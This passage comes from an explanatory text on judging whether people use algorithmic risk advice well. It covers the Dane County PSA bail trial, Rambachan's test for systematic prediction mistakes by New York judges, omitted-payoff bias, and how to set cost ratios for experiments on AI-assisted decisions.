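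| Judge set bail, all cases | 25.2% | 25.6% |

Judges who saw the PSA followed it somewhat more often, but they set bail equally often overall. When the outcome was a new crime, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in misses, unnecessary bail or the two combined.

They also asked whether the PSA would have done better without a judge. In the group where judges decided alone, the PSA would have set bail for 195 people whom the judges released, and released 89 for whom the judges set bail. The researchers knew how the 195 behaved, but not how the 89 would have behaved if released. They therefore calculated the best and worst possible results for the PSA, and repeated the comparison for every cost ratio from 0.01 to 100.

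| Outcome the court wants to prevent | Judges alone do better if unnecessary bail is at least this many times as bad as a mistaken release |
|---|---|
| Any new crime | 1.78 |
| Missed court date | 1.63 |
| New violent crime | 0.35 |

Below these ratios the data don't show whether judges or the PSA alone did better, and they didn't favour the PSA alone at any ratio in the range. Someone who considers a new crime worse than unnecessary bail therefore learns nothing from the first row. The last row is useful to more people, because judges do better even if a violent crime is almost three times as bad as unnecessary bail. Violent crimes followed only 5% of arrests, so most of the extra bail set by the PSA would have fallen on people who were not going to commit one. If a violent crime is considered ten times as bad, the data don't show which did better.

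Judges who saw the PSA went against it in about a quarter of cases. The trial doesn't support calling this underreliance, because always following the PSA was not clearly better than the judges' own decisions at any cost ratio. It also doesn't show that every rejection was right.

The analysis counts bail as correct whenever the defendant would have committed a crime if released on a signed promise. But some defendants pay the bail, go free and may offend anyway, so a decision counted as correct may not prevent a crime. *Triage Score* (2026) develops a broader framework that also handles choices with more than two options, and applies it to a randomised trial of the PSA in Utah.

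Comparing systems across a range of costs shows which one is better for people with different values. This approach is less suitable for grading laboratory participants who earned money under a single cost ratio.

### Decisions that no costs can explain

A researcher can also test whether any costs would make a person's decisions sensible. If none would, the researcher can conclude that the person is making mistakes without first settling what the costs are. *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2021) develops such a test and applies it to judges in New York City, who decide whether to release a defendant based on the risk that the defendant will fail to appear in court.

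Suppose a judge decides whether to release two groups of defendants, those who have missed court before and those with a clean record. If the judge weighs costs consistently, they apply one risk threshold to both groups, releasing people below it and detaining people above it. In the first group, 40% of those released miss court again. The average risk of the people released can't be higher than the threshold, so the threshold must be at least 40%. In the second group, the judge detains half. If at most 34% of those detained would have missed court, the threshold can't be higher than 34%. No single threshold fits both groups, even if the judge learned things in the courtroom that the researcher never saw.

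The 34% figure has to be inferred, because nobody observes how detained people would have behaved if released. Rambachan uses the fact that New York assigns judges to cases almost at random, so different judges see similar cases. Suppose one judge released 50 of 100 people with clean records, and 5 of those released missed court. A more lenient judge released 90 of 100 similar people, and 12 missed court. Even if the ten people the second judge detained would all have missed court, only 22 in 100 would miss court if everyone were released. Since 5 of the people the first judge released missed court, at most 17 of the 50 that judge detained would have done so, which is 34%.

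The test depends on two assumptions:

- **Some characteristics affect only the judge's beliefs.** In the example, a missed court date in the past changes how likely the judge thinks another one is, but not how bad it would be. Economists call this an exclusion restriction.
- **The data limit how detained people could have behaved.** The comparison with other judges provides the limit.

Rambachan proves that both are necessary. If every characteristic could affect the costs, or if the detained people could have behaved in any way, some set of costs and private information would explain any pattern of decisions.

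Under both assumptions, he estimates that at least 20% of New York judges between 2008 and 2013 made systematic mistakes in predicting who would fail to appear. The mistakes were concentrated among defendants at the lowest and highest predicted risk, whom the judges treated as more alike than they were. Letting an algorithm decide only those cases would have matched the judges' decisions or improved on them by up to 20%, on a measure that combines missed court dates with detentions. Replacing those judges completely could have made results up to 25% worse, depending on how much weight detention gets. Both figures assume the worst case for unobserved outcomes.

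The result depends on the exclusion restriction holding. A judge might face more public anger when someone with a record of missed court dates misses another. The record would then change how bad an error is for the judge as well as how likely it is, and decisions that fail the test could still be sensible.

The test is easier to use in experiments on AI advice because the researcher knows every outcome. Suppose participants understand the AI's stated probabilities and see two similar patients. A participant who treats the patient with a 30% chance of disease but not the one with a 60% chance is making a mistake, however bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. Passing the test shows much less than failing it. A participant who treats every patient the AI flags, even when only 5% of the flags are right, passes as long as a miss could be more than 19 times as bad as a false alarm.

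### How records from real work can mislead

Researchers can avoid artificial payoffs by studying how professionals use AI at work, but those professionals may be pursuing goals that are missing from the researchers' data. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues called this problem omitted-payoff bias in their 2018 study of New York judges.

Suppose one defendant has a 30% chance of missing court and a 1% chance of committing a violent crime, while another has a 15% chance of missing court and a 10% chance of committing a violent crime. An algorithm that predicts only missed court dates rates the first as riskier, but the judge releases the first and detains the second. If a violent crime is ten times as bad as a missed court date, the judge ranked them correctly, because the expected harm is 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.40 from releasing the first defendant and 0.15 + 1.00 = 1.15 from releasing the second. A researcher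 who looks only at court attendance will still conclude that the judge ignored good advice.

Comparing a group of judges with one algorithm makes the problem worse. Rambachan argues that the comparison by Kleinberg and colleagues supports conclusions about judges' mistakes only if all the judges have the same goals and equally good private information, and their goals don't change with the type of defendant. His own test allows judges to differ, but the researcher still has to list the characteristics that might affect the costs, which in the example should include any that predict violence.

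A recommendation can also change the costs for the person who receives it. As described earlier, McLaughlin and Spiess model a judge who pays an extra personal price for a release that goes wrong after the algorithm advised detention. Their model also allows for a price, $\Delta_I$, in the other direction, when the judge detains someone harmless whom the algorithm wanted to release. The threshold for detention then rises to:

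$$\frac{C_{FP}+\Delta_I}{C_{FP}+\Delta_I+C_{FN}}$$

In the earlier example, the extra loss lowered the judge's threshold from 25% to 12.5% when the algorithm recommended detention. If $\Delta_I$ is 1, the threshold rises to 40% when the algorithm recommends release. The judge then detains a defendant with a 30% risk if the algorithm recommends detention, but releases the same defendant if it recommends release.

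These penalties can come from audits or from fear of public criticism. McLaughlin and Spiess also derive them from the psychology of loss, in which people treat the recommended action as their reference point and feel a bad result more strongly if they departed from the recommendation.

In workplace records, this can look exactly like trust. Suppose an algorithm makes recommendations by tossing a coin, and a judge knows each defendant's true risk, which is spread evenly from 0 to 50%. If the judge detains defendants whose risk is above 25%, the judge agrees with half of the recommendations. With the two shifted thresholds, the judge agrees with 75% of recommendations to detain and 80% of recommendations to release. Agreement rises from 50% to 77.5%, although the judge knows the advice contains no information. A researcher might conclude that the algorithm had persuaded the judge and recommend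 training in the limits of algorithms, but the training would not change the judge's decisions.

The Dane County results would fit this explanation, since judges followed the PSA more often without making measurably better decisions. But the judges may instead have sincerely believed that the PSA reflected information they didn't have. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers could give some judges the risk information without a recommendation, or ask judges for their own estimate of the risk along with their decision.

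### Asking practitioners for the costs

When practitioners can say roughly how they weigh errors, researchers can use those values in an experiment. Hullman and colleagues suggest first running an exploratory study to find out what matters to people in the real setting, then using those values as the scoring rule for new participants in a second study. They cite the 2018 bus study by Fernandes and others as an example.

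For a chest X-ray study, the first stage might ask radiologists how many unnecessary follow-ups they would accept to catch one more case of pneumonia. If they answer seven, a miss is seven times as bad as a false alarm, and follow-up is warranted when the probability of pneumonia is above 12.5%. The second stage could then deduct 7 cents for each miss and 1 cent for each false alarm. Participants don't have to share the radiologists' values, because the experiment tests how well people use the AI once those values are fixed.

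Courts and probation services already make choices like this when they commission risk forecasts. *Nested Conformal Prediction Sets for Classification with Applications to Probation Data* (2021) describes forecasts fitted to cost ratios set by stakeholders. The model misclassified roughly 40% of the cases in each of three outcome classes, and the paper attributes many of these errors to the high relative costs. Such a model would look poor if judged by accuracy alone, partly because it was fitted to the stakeholders' priorities.

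Practitioners may state one cost ratio and act on another. The researcher can check by collecting probabilities and decisions from the same practitioners, as Agarwal and colleagues did, and comparing the thresholds in their decisions with their stated ratios. Practitioners will also disagree with one another. Chan and colleagues estimated ratios from 5.6 to 7.9 for most radiologists. That range is narrow enough that the researcher can pay participants according to the middle value and check whether the ranking of displays changes at either end. In bail decisions, people may not even agree on which error is worse, so a single middle value would hide the dispute.

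If an experiment pays participants by a ratio they state themselves, which might seem fairer, they can choose one that makes the task easy. Someone who declares a miss to be a thousand times as bad as a false alarm can answer "disease" every time and lose almost nothing, without ever looking at the AI's advice. Taking the ratio from one group and using it to pay another prevents this.
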